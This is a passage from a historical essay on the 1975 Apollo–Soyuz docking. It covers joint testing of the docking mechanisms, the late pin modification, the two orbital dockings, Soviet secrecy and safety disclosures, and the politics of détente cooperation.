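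Group 1 also lost hours at the same meeting debating which ship should launch first, a dispute that had little to do with vocabulary. The Americans wanted Apollo to go first because it could stay in orbit much longer and wait if the Soyuz launch failed. The Soviet engineers wanted Soyuz to go first and gave reasons the Americans could not follow. That evening Clarke Covington found an interpreter, Ross Lavroff, to read him the Soviet technical proposal aloud. Several hours in, Covington asked Lavroff to reread a passage saying that if Apollo could not get off the ground, the first Soyuz would come down and a second would be prepared for launch.

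Nobody had mentioned a second Soyuz. When Lunney asked about one the next morning, the Soviet side confirmed it, and the American argument no longer held. The information was in a document the Soviet side had handed over, but Ezell and Ezell report that no one in Houston ever learned why the Soviet engineers had not said so on the first day.

In October the Soviet side asked to lower the docking orbit from 232 kilometres to 222 and gave orbital mechanics as the reason. After much confusion, Covington asked whether Soyuz was too heavy for its rocket to lift any higher, which turned out to be the real reason. Covington told Ezell and Ezell that the lower orbit was "no big deal" for Apollo. They conclude that the Soviet engineers preferred giving a technical reason to admitting limits. This account comes from Covington, so the Soviet motives in it are an American's guess.

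Most of the Americans who went to Moscow that October caught an intestinal parasite. The docking team that went in December took pans for boiling water, hot plates, crackers and peanut butter, and came home in much better health.

Neither side could give the other orders, so a technical director had few remedies when the other side fell behind. Group 4 did badly at the June 1973 meeting in Moscow. Documents were late or missing, and Soviet delegates were sometimes absent without notice. The astronaut David Scott, who led the American delegation, raised this with Bushuyev, who promised to act. Scott reported that Bushuyev's steps did not fix everything. According to Ezell and Ezell, the episode strengthened Lunney's wish to sort out the documents and led to a formal mid-term review of the project that October.

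Swan remembered the language problem differently. In his paper for Rockwell, he wrote that the two sides had expected trouble but it never became significant, because the need to translate everything made people prepare thoroughly and state their requirements objectively. Engineers took lessons in each other's language, but technical meetings always had an interpreter. Swan was writing about docking hardware after a successful flight, while Frank was in the middle of the work and had to agree on flight plans and procedures, which consist mostly of words. Dietz's remark about diagrams may explain much of the difference.

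### Six joint tests

The two sides jointly tested only what affected the interface, since including a Soviet docking ring would have added nothing to a test of how the American mechanism withstood launch. Swan notes that the aerospace industry had never needed joint test programmes before. NASA wanted to keep Apollo's approach to testing and the Soviet engineers wanted to keep their own, so the Working Groups had to agree on how to run the joint tests before starting them.

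Ezell and Ezell credit Group 3 with six major joint tests in two years, taking more than 33 weeks. They were probably these:

| Joint test | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fifths-scale models | Moscow | 6–16 December 1972 |
| Development hardware, mating and dynamics | Houston | 16 September–24 December 1973 |
| Seals | Downey, California | 12–19 November 1973 |
| Qualification hardware, mating and dynamics | Houston | 1 July–5 September 1974 |
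| Preflight check of the flight units | Moscow | 23 October–11 December 1974 |
| Altered alignment pins | Downey, California | 16–23 January 1975 |

The periods add up to 34 weeks, counting the seal tests separately although they overlapped with the development tests.

For the first test, each country built a two-fifths-scale model of its docking mechanism. The Soviet side drafted the test plan and the Americans specified the dimensions of the models. The models fitted together whichever one was active. A few minor problems appeared, but the engineers had expected them and had already corrected the drawings. Ezell and Ezell quote Lunney telling his superior in Houston, Christopher Kraft, that he had not "placed a great deal of importance on the results". He was more pleased that the two sides had met their first hardware deadline. His caution was reasonable, since a small model can show whether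 shapes fit but reveals much less about friction and loads at full size.

The full-scale programme began with work on the seals. The engineers compared silicone seals of several shapes and hardnesses, testing them at the largest expected misalignment, at extreme temperatures, at various pressures and with a gap between the metal faces. According to Swan, they also used these tests to work out how staff from two countries would handle hardware and record results together. The seals caused problems for much of 1973. That summer Syromyatnikov agreed to supply a Soviet seal so that Rockwell could test both kinds, and in November Soviet specialists watched the verification tests that solved the problem.

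Engineers ran the dynamic tests on a simulator in Houston that combined a computer with machinery for moving one docking mechanism relative to the other. The simulator could produce every kind of misalignment between two ships because it allowed movement in three directions and rotation about three axes. Engineers tested combinations of misalignment and contact speed, up to the worst case they thought possible. In the mating tests, they joined the two mechanisms to check that the latches held, the structure was sound and either side could undock in an emergency.

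In 1973 the engineers tested development hardware. For the 1974 qualification tests, they used mechanisms built to flight specifications and ran them at −40 °C, room temperature and 70 °C.

Engineers tested the flight units last. In Moscow, they docked each country's prime unit first with the other country's prime unit and then with the other country's backup. If either country had needed to fly its backup, that unit would already have docked with the other country's prime unit.

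Other groups also tested whatever passed between the ships. Group 4 spent two months in Houston in early 1974 connecting American and Soviet radio and intercom equipment. It found several mismatches in the cable connections and audio circuits, which the engineers corrected.

### What the latches, seals and grease revealed

One of the most useful findings came from a design review in Moscow on 12 and 13 October 1972, before any joint test. Don Wade, then the American chairman of Group 3, and Syromyatnikov presented their drawings and data to Lunney and Bushuyev, who identified three problems. The spring meant to push the ships apart at undocking might fail to compress and prevent docking, the structural latches might open by accident, and there was a problem with the indicators.

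The American mechanism indicated whether each of its eight structural latches was working but not whether the seals were compressed, so an Apollo crew might not know whether the tunnel was airtight. The Soviet mechanism showed the state of the seals but not the latches. The two directors were more concerned about the latches, because the tunnel's strength depended on all eight. They asked Group 3 for recommendations in December and January.

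By the time of the flight, the Soyuz crew did have an indicator showing that the latches had fully closed, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Mission Evaluation Report* (1975). On the American side, a small load cell at each latch measured how hard the latch was pulling. After the first docking, Slayton read all eight load cells while the Soyuz crew checked the seals. Each crew was still using the information its own country's designers had thought most important, but together they had information about both the latch loads and the seals.

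Engineers found the leftover grease during the 1974 qualification tests. In the cold test, with the Soviet mechanism in the active role, the results did not match those from 1973 or the Soviet engineers' calculations. In the hot test that followed, oil leaked from the attenuator rods. Someone had packed the hollow rods with grease to prevent rust and had not removed it before the test. The grease had gummed up some of the moving parts, and the unit worked properly once the engineers cleaned the grease out. The second Soviet test unit and the flight units in Moscow did not have this problem.

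This mistake was made in the workshop, so checking the drawings would not have revealed it. The engineers noticed it because they could compare the new figures with two existing sets, and because they ran the mechanism at temperatures where thick grease would stiffen or leak.

### Changing the pins after the freeze

The most serious disagreement about the hardware was among the Americans. It began in October 1974 at Rockwell's factory in Downey, during NASA's acceptance tests of the American flight mechanisms. Engineers joined two of the mechanisms on a horizontal stand, where rails with roller bearings kept the extended guide ring from sagging under its own weight. The ring caught but did not pull all the way back, leaving a gap of about 6 millimetres. In orbit, a gap like that would have stopped the crews from moving between the ships.

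The problem was that the stand's rails were slightly out of line, and when the engineers adjusted them the mechanism closed without trouble. Lunney was still uneasy and asked for more analysis. Meanwhile, Bob White, who had succeeded Wade as American chairman of Group 3, went to Moscow with eleven specialists and two of the American units for the preflight check.

In an analysis for Rockwell, Earl Holman concluded that the pins which line up the two ships at the end of retraction could jam in their sockets. Lunney explained how in a telex to Bushuyev on 8 November. A pin would jam if it stopped and slipped back about half a millimetre while entering the narrow, cylindrical part of the socket, the socket then rotated as far as it could, and the pin was also under a sideways load of about 136 kilograms or more. Lunney's engineers predicted that the worst sideways loads in flight would be between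 113 and 204 kilograms, so the load condition could well be met.

If a pin stuck, the motor pulling back the guide ring could stall and overload one of its three cables. If the cable broke, the American mechanism would be useless in either the active or the passive role, and the flight would fail in its main purpose.

White disagreed. He thought Rockwell had assumed conditions that were unlikely to occur in space, and that changing flight hardware so late would probably create new problems to fix one that might never occur. His position also fit the two countries' agreement to freeze the interface design after the qualification tests, which had ended in September.

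Lunney consulted NASA headquarters and Rockwell, and decided to make the change anyway. The altered parts later worked, but that does not show that the originals would have jammed. White and Lunney disagreed about how likely the fault was, and a failure would have been worse for Lunney because NASA had no second Apollo ready to try again.

Lunney could overrule White, but he had no authority over the Soviet engineers. In flight, each country's pins would enter the other's sockets. In his telex, Lunney suggested that the best solution might be for each country to fit a new, non-rotating socket and leave the American pin unchanged. He asked Bushuyev to start making one.

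The Soviet engineers would not change their parts. Their socket was installed from behind, before the drive that connected the six attenuator rods. To replace it, they would have had to take much of the mechanism apart and readjust all six rods. All three of their flight units were already assembled, and the work would have put the launch date in question.

White and Syromyatnikov found a solution that left the Soviet hardware unchanged. The Americans would change both their own pin and their own socket, so each pair would still contain one new part. White recalled that Syromyatnikov was sympathetic and agreed that the change was necessary. White thought Bushuyev would have been very hard to persuade without Syromyatnikov's support. Lunney and the Soviet engineer V. A. Timchenko confirmed the arrangement by telephone on 19 November, and the group recorded it in signed minutes three days later.

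Rockwell sent engineers to Moscow with the new parts and predicted that the work would take four days, but it took four or five hours for each unit. Half of White's team altered one unit while the rest kept testing the other. The work delayed the preflight check by only two days. In January 1975, the engineers tested the altered parts against a Soviet mechanism at Downey, and the parts no longer jammed.

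Lunney could therefore change the design despite the freeze, but he had to explain the fault, give figures for it, get the Soviet side's consent and accept another joint test. The Soviet side agreed on the condition that the Americans did all the work.

Syromyatnikov was less diplomatic in print. According to Ezell and Ezell's summary, he wrote that the Soviet mechanism had never caused a problem in manufacture, testing or flight, while the American one, "a copy of an existing Soviet design", had often caused concern. The pins support part of this account. But the greasy rods in Houston were Soviet, even if the design was not to blame, and the American mechanism differed from the Soviet one in its attenuators and in how it pulled back the ring. Ezell and Ezell relied heavily on interviews with White, so their version has a national perspective too.

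### Two dockings in orbit

The first docking, on 17 July 1975, was uneventful. Stafford flew Apollo, whose docking mechanism was active, and reached Soyuz about six minutes early, with almost no tilt between the ships. That night the crew looked through Apollo's alignment sight and found it centred on the bolt in the middle of the Soyuz docking target. According to Ezell and Ezell, Stafford told President Gerald Ford that this was the smoothest of the three docking systems he had used. The ships stayed together for almost 44 hours.

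The second docking, on 19 July, tested the Soyuz mechanism in the active role and was much rougher. Slayton, who was flying Apollo, could see Soyuz against the black sky, but at about 100 metres it passed in front of the sunlit Earth, and the glare washed out both the docking target and the markings in his sight. He carried on "by the seat of the pants", he said afterwards. NASA's evaluation gives a contact speed of 0.15 to 0.18 metres per second, slower than Stafford's, and puts the centre lines 70 to 100 millimetres apart, both well within the agreed limits.

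After contact, Slayton fired four thrusters for about five seconds to push the ships together for capture, as planned. During the last three and a half seconds, two other thrusters were pushing Apollo sideways, and the joined ships began to swing. By the time the crew switched on automatic control, the ships had turned more than 50 degrees from their intended position. Apollo's antenna lost its lock, and an alarm warned that the guidance system was close to losing its reference. The autopilot could not stop the motion, so the crew used the hand controller. Throughout this, the Soyuz mechanism kept hold of Apollo, lined up the two ships, pulled in its ring and closed its latches.

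Accounts differ on what Slayton did wrong. Ezell and Ezell, relying on White, write that he accidentally fired the roll thrusters for about three seconds. NASA describes a command to move sideways, not to roll, and does not call it accidental. NASA's account is more detailed and came out four months after White's interview, so it is probably the better guide to which thrusters fired. In both accounts, a sideways push of about three seconds set off the swinging.

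Accounts also disagree about whether the docking was dangerous. Syromyatnikov worried at first that it had strained the Soviet mechanism. Ezell and Ezell say the docking stayed within the safety limits, while RussianSpaceWeb says Slayton exceeded some of the limits and put excessive loads on the mechanism, which withstood them. The contact speed and alignment were acceptable, but those figures describe the moment of contact and do not cover a thruster firing afterwards. NASA's evaluation reports that the mechanism worked properly but does not give the loads on it. Syromyatnikov eventually conceded that "the mechanism functioned well under unfavorable conditions".

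RussianSpaceWeb also says that Soyuz manoeuvred for the second docking while Apollo stayed passive, but NASA states that Apollo manoeuvred both times. Soyuz turned to face the right way beforehand, which may explain the confusion, but Slayton closed the distance in Apollo.

Soyuz released Apollo with its own mechanism just under three hours later. The flight had shown that either country's docking mechanism could catch and release the other's, but not that a Soyuz could fly up to a drifting Apollo, which a Soviet crew would have had to do to rescue an American one.

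## What neither side could inspect: secrecy, disclosures and safety reports

By December 1974, engineers from both countries had measured, joined and separated the docking mechanisms that would fly, but they had seen much less of everything else. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975), the docking gear was for practical purposes the only Soviet flight hardware Americans had examined so closely. Congress set up the independent panel after a launch-pad fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and it advised NASA's administrator on the safety of every crewed flight.

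An American visiting Soyuz would breathe air from a Soviet oxygen generator and rely on Soviet seals and wiring. NASA had to judge this equipment mostly from what Soviet engineers chose to tell it.

### Soviet secrecy

The organisations that built Soviet spacecraft also built missiles, so the Soviet government feared that visitors to the space programme would learn about the missiles. The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* draws on documents that Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, released in 2020 to describe how officials dealt with this. The documents come from the Ministry of General Machine Building, which ran the space programme, and cover November 1969 to June 1975.

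One difficulty was that Americans and foreign journalists would have to be in a Soviet control centre during the flight. On 29 December 1972, the ministry ordered what was in effect a new centre at TsNIIMash, a secret research institute in the Moscow suburb of Kaliningrad. The institute had to isolate its defence work, limit where the Americans could go and prevent unofficial contact between them and its specialists. Each leading organisation in the project had to list the employees who could deal directly with Americans and take them off military work while they did so. The KGB checked that everyone complied.

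These rules protected secrets, but they also allowed more contact than the Soviet programme had permitted before, because an engineer who no longer worked on missiles had fewer current secrets to give away.

The Americans knew Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, as a professor at the Academy of Sciences, but he had worked on missiles and spacecraft since 1946 and was one of Korolev's most senior designers. In July 1973 the ministry named him Chief Designer for the joint project. Georgy Tyulin, the deputy minister ultimately responsible for the project, never met any of the Americans, and his name was not publicly linked to the space programme until the late 1980s.

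Bushuyev's false title did little harm, since he had the knowledge and authority that Lunney needed in a counterpart. But the documents also show that the Americans heard a more cheerful account of progress than Soviet officials gave one another. In September 1973 a ministry document called the work on ground command and communications "absolutely unsatisfactory". At the mid-term review that October, Ezell and Ezell report, Lunney and Bushuyev told their superiors that all technical work was on schedule. A few weeks later senior ministry officials complained that the attitude control system of the new Soyuz was still unreliable.

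The first uncrewed test of that Soyuz, in April 1974, is a clearer case. Ezell and Ezell call both this test and a second one in August "unqualified successes". According to the ministry's documents, the capsule made a ballistic descent in April, which is steeper than a guided one and harder on a crew. In July the minister, Sergei Afanasyev, formally reprimanded Bushuyev over it. Bushuyev and Lunney discussed the two flights at length a few weeks later, so either Bushuyev left out the bad landing or the Americans did not think it worth recording. The landing mattered only a little to NASA, because an American would have come down in a Soyuz only in an emergency.

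The American side had restrictions too. *NASA Astronauts on Soyuz* (NASA, 2010) says that each country closely watched the other's visiting engineers, and that NASA staff had to show that they needed information for the flight before they could ask for it. In 1976, the year after the flight, the Smithsonian's new air and space museum in Washington displayed a mock-up of the joined ships. According to The Space Review, American intelligence officers came one evening to measure the Soyuz.

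### Each side's reports on its own ship

Each side wrote the safety assessment reports on its own spacecraft, and engineers and managers from both countries reviewed and approved them. The reports covered only rendezvous, docking, the crews' visits and undocking, and left out both countries' launch rockets. NASA summarises seven reports on Soyuz:

| Subject of the Soviet report | Danger | Safeguards it described |
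|---|---|---|
| Structural latches | Latches open by accident and the tunnel loses its air | Mechanical, electrical and procedural guards |
| Propulsion and control | The ship cannot hold its position | Two full sets of thrusters and sensors, with key instruments in threes |
| Fire | Wiring or materials ignite | Electronics outside the cabin in nitrogen, and oxygen kept to 31 per cent or less |
| Pyrotechnics | Explosive devices fire too early | Protected circuits and tests with radio waves |
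| Cabin pressure | Air leaks out or pressure builds up | Enough gas to offset a hole 5 millimetres across |
| Manufacture and testing | New equipment has a hidden fault | Ground tests followed by test flights |
| Radio commands | A false or garbled command reaches the ship | Protection against errors by operators and equipment |

The two sides had different ideas of how much a report should contain. When they compared drafts in Moscow in June 1973, Bushuyev was surprised by the detail in the American one. According to Ezell and Ezell, it described control failures on the earlier American flights Gemini VIII and Apollo 13. At the same meeting, the Soviet delegates were reluctant to hand over data on how Soyuz would be controlled while docked, although earlier documents called for it. Viktor Legostayev, the Soviet chairman of the guidance group, made a special trip to Houston in July to supply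 it.

NASA's engineers found it helpful to offer a description of an Apollo system before asking about the same system in Soyuz. According to NASA, the Soviet engineers sometimes refused the American document because they knew they would have to give as much detail in return.

A country that writes the report on its own ship can leave things out, so NASA's safety office in Houston also did its own studies. It listed eleven events that could harm a crew, including explosion, decompression, fire, toxic air and a failure to separate, and worked backwards from each to the faults that could cause it. NASA then asked the Soviet side about the gaps this revealed. For example, before accepting that Soyuz would not explode, the office wanted to know how much stronger the pressure tanks were than they needed to be, and whether the batteries could vent their gas under abnormal conditions.

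The two sides disagreed about fire safety on Soyuz. If the orbital module caught fire, the crew would leave it, shut the hatch and vent its air into space. The Soviet engineers did not consider a fire starting in the other cabin, the descent vehicle, to be a credible failure, and Soyuz had no dedicated fire-fighting equipment. The American safety panel asked what would happen if an astronaut fled into the descent vehicle and the fire had ruined the equipment for refilling the orbital module with air. NASA answered that he would have to return to Earth in the Soyuz.

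NASA did its own analysis in the Houston studies but had little independent evidence to work from. Its report on the Soyuz electrical system, for instance, drew on lectures by the Soviet engineer V. A. Timchenko. The engineers still learned enough to change their initial impression that Soyuz was inferior to Apollo. They found that some critical Soyuz control systems had three layers of backup where Apollo had two.

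Incomplete information had hurt Soyuz's reputation. In January 1974 *Aviation Week*, drawing on conversations with astronauts, reported that Soyuz was in some respects less capable than the Mercury capsules of the early 1960s. Ezell and Ezell note that NASA's team did not yet fully understand the Soyuz control system, which was mostly automated, with the crew monitoring it. Legostayev cleared up the confusion in a briefing that June.

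### Radio waves, thrusters and oxygen

Some hazards arose only when the two ships came together. Soyuz used small explosive charges for several jobs, including an emergency release of the docking hooks, and these charges were much more sensitive than the American ones. NASA lists the highest power at which the charges were sure not to fire as 1 watt for Apollo and 1.5 milliwatts for Soyuz.

1 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 670

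NASA had to be certain that the signal from Apollo's strong radio antenna could not set off the charges holding the two ships together. The American devices could tolerate about 670 times as much power as the Soviet ones. The Americans fitted switches that could keep the antenna from pointing in certain directions. The Soviet side tested its charges in November 1974, and they did not fire even with a margin of 20 to 30 decibels, or 100 to 1,000 times the power. After that, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought the limits on the antenna might prove unnecessary.

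The Soviet engineers worried about Apollo's thrusters. Apollo was the heavier and more powerful ship, and a sharp turn while docked could strain the Soyuz solar panels. Exhaust from Apollo's forward-firing thrusters might also damage Soyuz, and in 1973 the Americans agreed to supply data on what it could do to the docking seals. Ezell and Ezell report that by the time of the flight, the Americans had agreed to use only two of Apollo's four roll thrusters while docked. They had also agreed to shut off the forward-firing thrusters within two seconds of capture and leave them off until the ships had separated.

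Apollo's cabin atmosphere was the other obvious worry for a Soviet engineer, since most things burn fiercely in nearly pure oxygen. Walter Guy, the American chairman of the life-support group, recalled films of cosmonauts in what looked like wool clothes and fur hats, and doubted that anyone had considered whether they would burn. To meet NASA's requirements, the Soviet side agreed to use American flammability tests and to certify every item its crew would carry into Apollo.

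NASA offered fireproof cloth for the cosmonauts' suits. I. V. Lavrov, Guy's Soviet counterpart, declined it, had his own team develop a cloth called Lola, and brought samples to Houston for testing during development. Lola stopped burning on its own in pure oxygen, while the cloth the astronauts wore tended to burn slowly. Guy told Ezell and Ezell that the Soviet material was better in this respect. NASA didn't need to know how the Soviet side made the cloth, because it could test how samples burned.

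### A safety panel without first-hand data

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had to advise NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, on Soyuz, a ship it could not inspect. One member watched the docking tests in Moscow, but the panel learned about most of the ship by questioning the NASA engineers who worked with the Soviet side, and it openly stated that it lacked first-hand data. The engineers had inferred some of what they told the panel. For example, they reasoned that the Soviet organisation must have a sound system for recording design changes, because its people always knew how a part as built differed from the drawing.

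The panel had little information on the seals between the Soyuz modules, but it was reassured that two cosmonauts would have been living behind those seals for more than two days by the time an astronaut came aboard.

On 6 February 1975 four of the panel's members went to Houston to meet Bushuyev. They had prepared questions, including one from Lieutenant General Warren Johnson, who ran the Defense Nuclear Agency. Lunney feared that this would feel like an interrogation and offered to raise the topics himself. According to Ezell and Ezell, he also asked the members to imagine themselves as a Soviet safety board. During a recent check of Apollo a warning light had come on, and when NASA found nothing wrong it simply disconnected the light. Lunney asked how that would look to a foreigner who knew that the cabin would be full of oxygen and that a short circuit could start a fire.

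The interpreter worried instead about the Russian word *bezopasnost'*, which means both safety and security. He took care to explain to Bushuyev that the panel had nothing to do with American intelligence.

Bushuyev told the panel that the safety reports covered its concerns and that the crews and controllers had trained for emergencies. This added little evidence, although the members left convinced that the two directors could work together. The panel had firmer support for its written conclusion, presented in Washington the day before, that the joint part of the flight was about as safe as earlier American flights in Earth orbit. It cited the tests of the Soyuz systems that the joint flight would use, the planning for emergencies, and a flight plan that limited what either ship could do to the other.

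The flight plan was probably the best of these reasons, because it depended least on Soviet candour. Soyuz would be passive for most of the joint operations, and Apollo had enough power to override a misfiring Soyuz thruster. Apollo would not take off until a working Soyuz was in orbit. The panel still asked Fletcher to look further at a few matters, including the risk of the ships undocking too early, and radio interference, since nobody could test the two complete spacecraft together on the ground.

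### What the Soviet side told NASA about its failures

In June 1971, three cosmonauts died when Soyuz 11 lost its air on the way home from the first Salyut station. For more than two years the Americans had only fragments of an explanation. Early Soviet reports used a word that could mean either a failed seal or a loss of airtightness. In December 1971 Lavrov seemed to tell an American privately that a valve was to blame, but as late as June 1973 the cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov told reporters that the cause was a hatch's seals.

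Ezell and Ezell set out the full account of the accident that Bushuyev gave in Moscow in October 1973. Twelve explosive cartridges separated the crew's capsule from the orbital module before landing. They should have fired in sequence but fired all at once, and the jolt opened a valve that should have stayed shut until much later in the descent. The crew were then 168 kilometres up, and the loss of air killed them within about 30 seconds. The cabin was empty of air about three and a half minutes after the cartridges fired, and stayed that way for nearly twelve minutes.

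Soviet investigators' main evidence was that the ship's control thrusters had fired to counter the push of the escaping air and that there were traces of explosive powder in the throat of the valve.

Houston's life-support specialists compared this account with the measurements Soyuz 11 had transmitted and found the two entirely consistent. Those measurements also came from the Soviet side, so the comparison could test the account's consistency but not independently confirm it. The test was still demanding, because engineers can calculate how fast air leaves a cabin of known size through a known opening, and a false explanation would have had to fit both the pressure readings and the thruster firings.

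American specialists already believed that this fault could not endanger the crews while the ships were docked, so NASA did not strictly need the account. Those present thought Bushuyev had needed to persuade many people at home before he could give it. Ezell and Ezell treat the disclosure as an important step towards trust.

Low used the same visit to ask about two spacecraft that Western newspapers had reported as failures that summer, Salyut 2 and Cosmos 557 ("Cosmos" was a general label for Soviet satellites). Boris Petrov of the Academy answered him. A year later the directors recorded an explanation of Soyuz 15, which had failed to dock with the Salyut 3 station. After the Cold War, historians with access to Soviet sources were able to establish what these flights had been:

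| Flight | What the Soviet side told NASA | What later histories established |
|---|---|---|
| Salyut 2, April 1973 | A test of an updated station's automatic controls, with no plan to send a crew | The first Almaz, a military reconnaissance station under a civilian name. It was meant for a crew but lost pressure within two weeks |
| Cosmos 557, May 1973 | Not related to human spaceflight | A civilian Salyut station meant for crews. It used up its control fuel soon after launch, and the "Cosmos" label hid the failure |
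| Soyuz 15, August 1974 | A test of automatic docking equipment, followed by a planned night landing | An attempt to put a crew aboard Salyut 3, another Almaz, for some weeks. The automatic rendezvous system failed and the crew came home early |

Petrov's answers were misleading on the points Low had raised, and NASA had no telemetry to check them against. Ezell and Ezell, writing before the facts came out, suggested that the Soviet programme relied more on test flights than NASA did. Two of the three spacecraft were connected with secret military stations. The third was civilian, and the motive for misleading NASA about it was probably embarrassment.

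The explanation of Soyuz 15 was true on the point NASA most needed to know, that the joint flight would not use the faulty equipment. The Space Review lists the removal of the Salyut rendezvous radar among the changes made to Soyuz for the joint flight, and Apollo would carry out the approach anyway.

NASA was in a much better position with Soyuz 16, the rehearsal flight of December 1974, because it could follow the ship with its own tracking stations. The Soviet side had offered five days' notice of the launch if NASA would keep the date from the press. Lunney replied that he would rather not be told until NASA was free to announce the launch. About four and a half hours after lift-off, Timchenko telephoned Lunney with the figures the trackers needed.

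### Senator Proxmire's objection

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who had long opposed much of NASA's work, was the flight's most persistent critic. After Soyuz 15, he asked Fletcher for a complete Soyuz safety review and wrote that NASA should not risk astronauts' lives for the intangible diplomatic benefits of détente. His case grew stronger on 5 April 1975, when a Soyuz rocket failed during launch and its two cosmonauts made an emergency landing.

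In May, Bushuyev explained the accident to the Americans in detail, although rockets were outside the agreed exchange of information. A relay had failed, and some of the explosive latches between two stages of the rocket had fired too soon. He told them that the rockets for the joint flight had a different relay and different circuits, and that this version had already flown ten times. Fletcher sent Proxmire a summary on 4 June. Ezell and Ezell report that NASA had studied the Soviet data and concluded that the fault posed no danger to the Apollo crew. That conclusion depended little on the relay, because Apollo would have stayed on the ground if the Soyuz had failed to reach orbit.

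On 2 July Proxmire made a more specific objection. He wanted NASA to wait until two other cosmonauts, then aboard the Salyut 4 station, had landed, because Carl Duckett of the Central Intelligence Agency had told a Senate subcommittee that he did not think the Soviet side was "in good shape to handle two missions at once".

Fletcher answered the next day. Bushuyev had promised separate control centres and separate teams, with priority for the joint flight if both missions needed the same tracking station. NASA's own specialists had calculated how often that would happen. According to Ezell and Ezell, they found two occasions during the flight, one lasting about half a minute and the other about a minute and a half. The calculation was a good reply to the worry about shared stations because NASA could work out the orbits without Soviet help, but it could not show how well Soviet controllers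 would cope with an emergency.

On the eve of the launch, Proxmire released a longer list of objections based on CIA data. One was that the Soyuz rendezvous and docking system had failed almost half the time, but this was irrelevant to a flight that used a new docking mechanism and had Apollo make the approach. He also argued that Soviet training and ground control were inferior, a question on which NASA was relying on its own staff's impressions. Stafford, the Apollo commander, thought Proxmire was simply against spaceflight, which may have been true but did not answer the objection about training and ground control.

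George Low shared part of the concern. After the final readiness review in Moscow in May, he wrote that no single person was in charge of either the crews or the flight directors, and that he was "still not convinced" this would not cause trouble in an unforeseen emergency. He signed the approval anyway. The joint part of the flight never seriously tested the arrangement.

### The fault that nobody was looking for

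The only fault that put anyone in hospital occurred five days after the ships had parted, when toxic gas from one of Apollo's own thrusters entered its cabin. NASA had been flying crews in this type of spacecraft since 1968. The joint safety reports covered the flight only up to undocking. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had found no increase in hazards over earlier missions in the part of the flight that Apollo made alone.

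The accident happened on Apollo, even though NASA had every drawing and test record for it. NASA's lack of access to most of Soyuz caused no accident. Both sides needed proof that the docking mechanisms would hold, seal and release, because a failure could have trapped or killed both crews. They could get that proof by testing the hardware together. For the rest of Soyuz, NASA could settle for reasonable confidence, because the ship had a long flight record, the Soviet Union was risking its own cosmonauts in it, and the flight plan left it few ways to harm Apollo. Petrov could mislead Low about a military space station without putting the docking at risk, because the agreement placed no limits on Soviet stations. If two AI developers agreed to limit what they build, a false answer about what one of them was building could hide a breach of the agreement.

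## Why both governments kept the agreement and then let it lapse

Either government could have withdrawn before the docking in July 1975, and no outside body could have forced it to continue. Both stayed in because the flight offered them things they could not get alone. They wanted different things, and most of their reasons for cooperating ended with the flight.

### What each side wanted and what it risked

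Soviet officials turned down or ignored most American proposals for joint work in the 1960s, then in 1970 accepted one for a common docking mechanism. *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, offers a technical and a political explanation. The technical explanation is that Soviet planners may have hoped to learn from the Americans. Soyuz 3 had approached Soyuz 2 in 1968 but did not dock, and a year later three Soyuz ships flew together without the expected docking. The political explanation is that a joint flight would improve the Soviet Union's image at home and abroad.

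The political explanation fits later events better. The Soviet design became the baseline for the joint docking mechanism, so Soviet engineers did not adopt an American one. The flight also let the Soviet Union, which had lost the race to the Moon, appear as the technical equal of the United States. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Soviet newspapers reported that American specialists admired "the high technical qualities of the Soyuz", while American reports called the ship primitive.

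Nixon and Kissinger wanted a visible product of détente. The two governments signed eleven agreements on scientific and technical cooperation between 1972 and 1974, on subjects including farming and artificial hearts, but only the docking could show astronauts and cosmonauts shaking hands in orbit.

NASA wanted to keep flying astronauts, but its last Skylab crew came home on 8 February 1974 and the Space Shuttle was years away. Ezell and Ezell recount that NASA considered launching its spare Skylab station but gave up the idea in mid-1971 because it would have taken money from the Shuttle. The joint flight was cheaper, costing NASA $214 million plus a leftover Apollo spacecraft and rocket worth about $100 million. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's Houston center, said the flight had been good for morale and had kept the flight team working.

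Both governments also said they wanted to be able to rescue each other's crews. In 1975 this was the weakest reason for the flight, because the Apollo that docked with Soyuz was the last one NASA flew. A universal docking mechanism would help a stranded crew only if both countries fitted it to their later ships, and neither had promised to.

Each side also took risks. The Americans might give away technology, and they might lend the Soviet programme prestige by treating it as an equal. Senator Proxmire thought they were also risking the astronauts' lives. The Soviet government had to let foreigners into a secretive programme and accept live television coverage of a flight that might fail.

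### A decided race and a fixed date

Kennedy's proposed joint Moon expedition would have meant sharing an achievement that each country still hoped to claim alone. By 1972 the race to the Moon was over. Soviet officials insisted after Apollo 11 that there had never been a race, which may have made it easier for them to cooperate without admitting defeat.

The agreement covered a single flight with a set date. Ezell and Ezell contrast this with the strategic arms talks, which had no comparable timetable. Once both sides had agreed to fly in July 1975, their engineers had to build, test and deliver hardware in a fixed order. If either government had stalled, the other would have noticed at the next joint test.

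Work on the docking continued through two serious political strains. In October 1973, the month of the mid-term review in Moscow, American forces went on nuclear alert during the Arab–Israeli war. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected a trade agreement with the United States because Congress had tied it to Jewish emigration. The timetable probably helped the project survive, but the leaders of both countries also still wanted détente to succeed.

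### Frutkin's rules

Arnold Frutkin, who went to Moscow with Low in April 1972, had run NASA's international programmes since 1959. Under the rules associated with him, NASA took on one specific project at a time, and engineers settled what was feasible before politicians committed themselves. Each country paid for its own share, with no exchange of funds, and built and took responsibility for its own hardware. The engineers kept the interface "clean", meaning simple enough that neither side had to know much about the other's equipment.

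NASA had learned to be specific from its disappointment with the Dryden–Blagonravov agreement of 1962. Under that agreement, Soviet weather data arrived late and in poor condition. A joint study of space biology and medicine did not appear until 1975, partly because Soviet replies took up to two years. When the two sides negotiated again in January 1971, Soviet officials preferred general agreements, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and NASA held out for goals as specific as possible.

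Low was just as careful with the summit agreement. On 20 May 1972, four days before the signing, the Soviet side sent back a much longer draft than the one it had received. Low spent that Saturday afternoon and half the night at the State Department revising it. Ezell and Ezell report that his only major change was to remove communications satellites. In the United States these were a commercial business, and NASA had no authority to negotiate for private companies.

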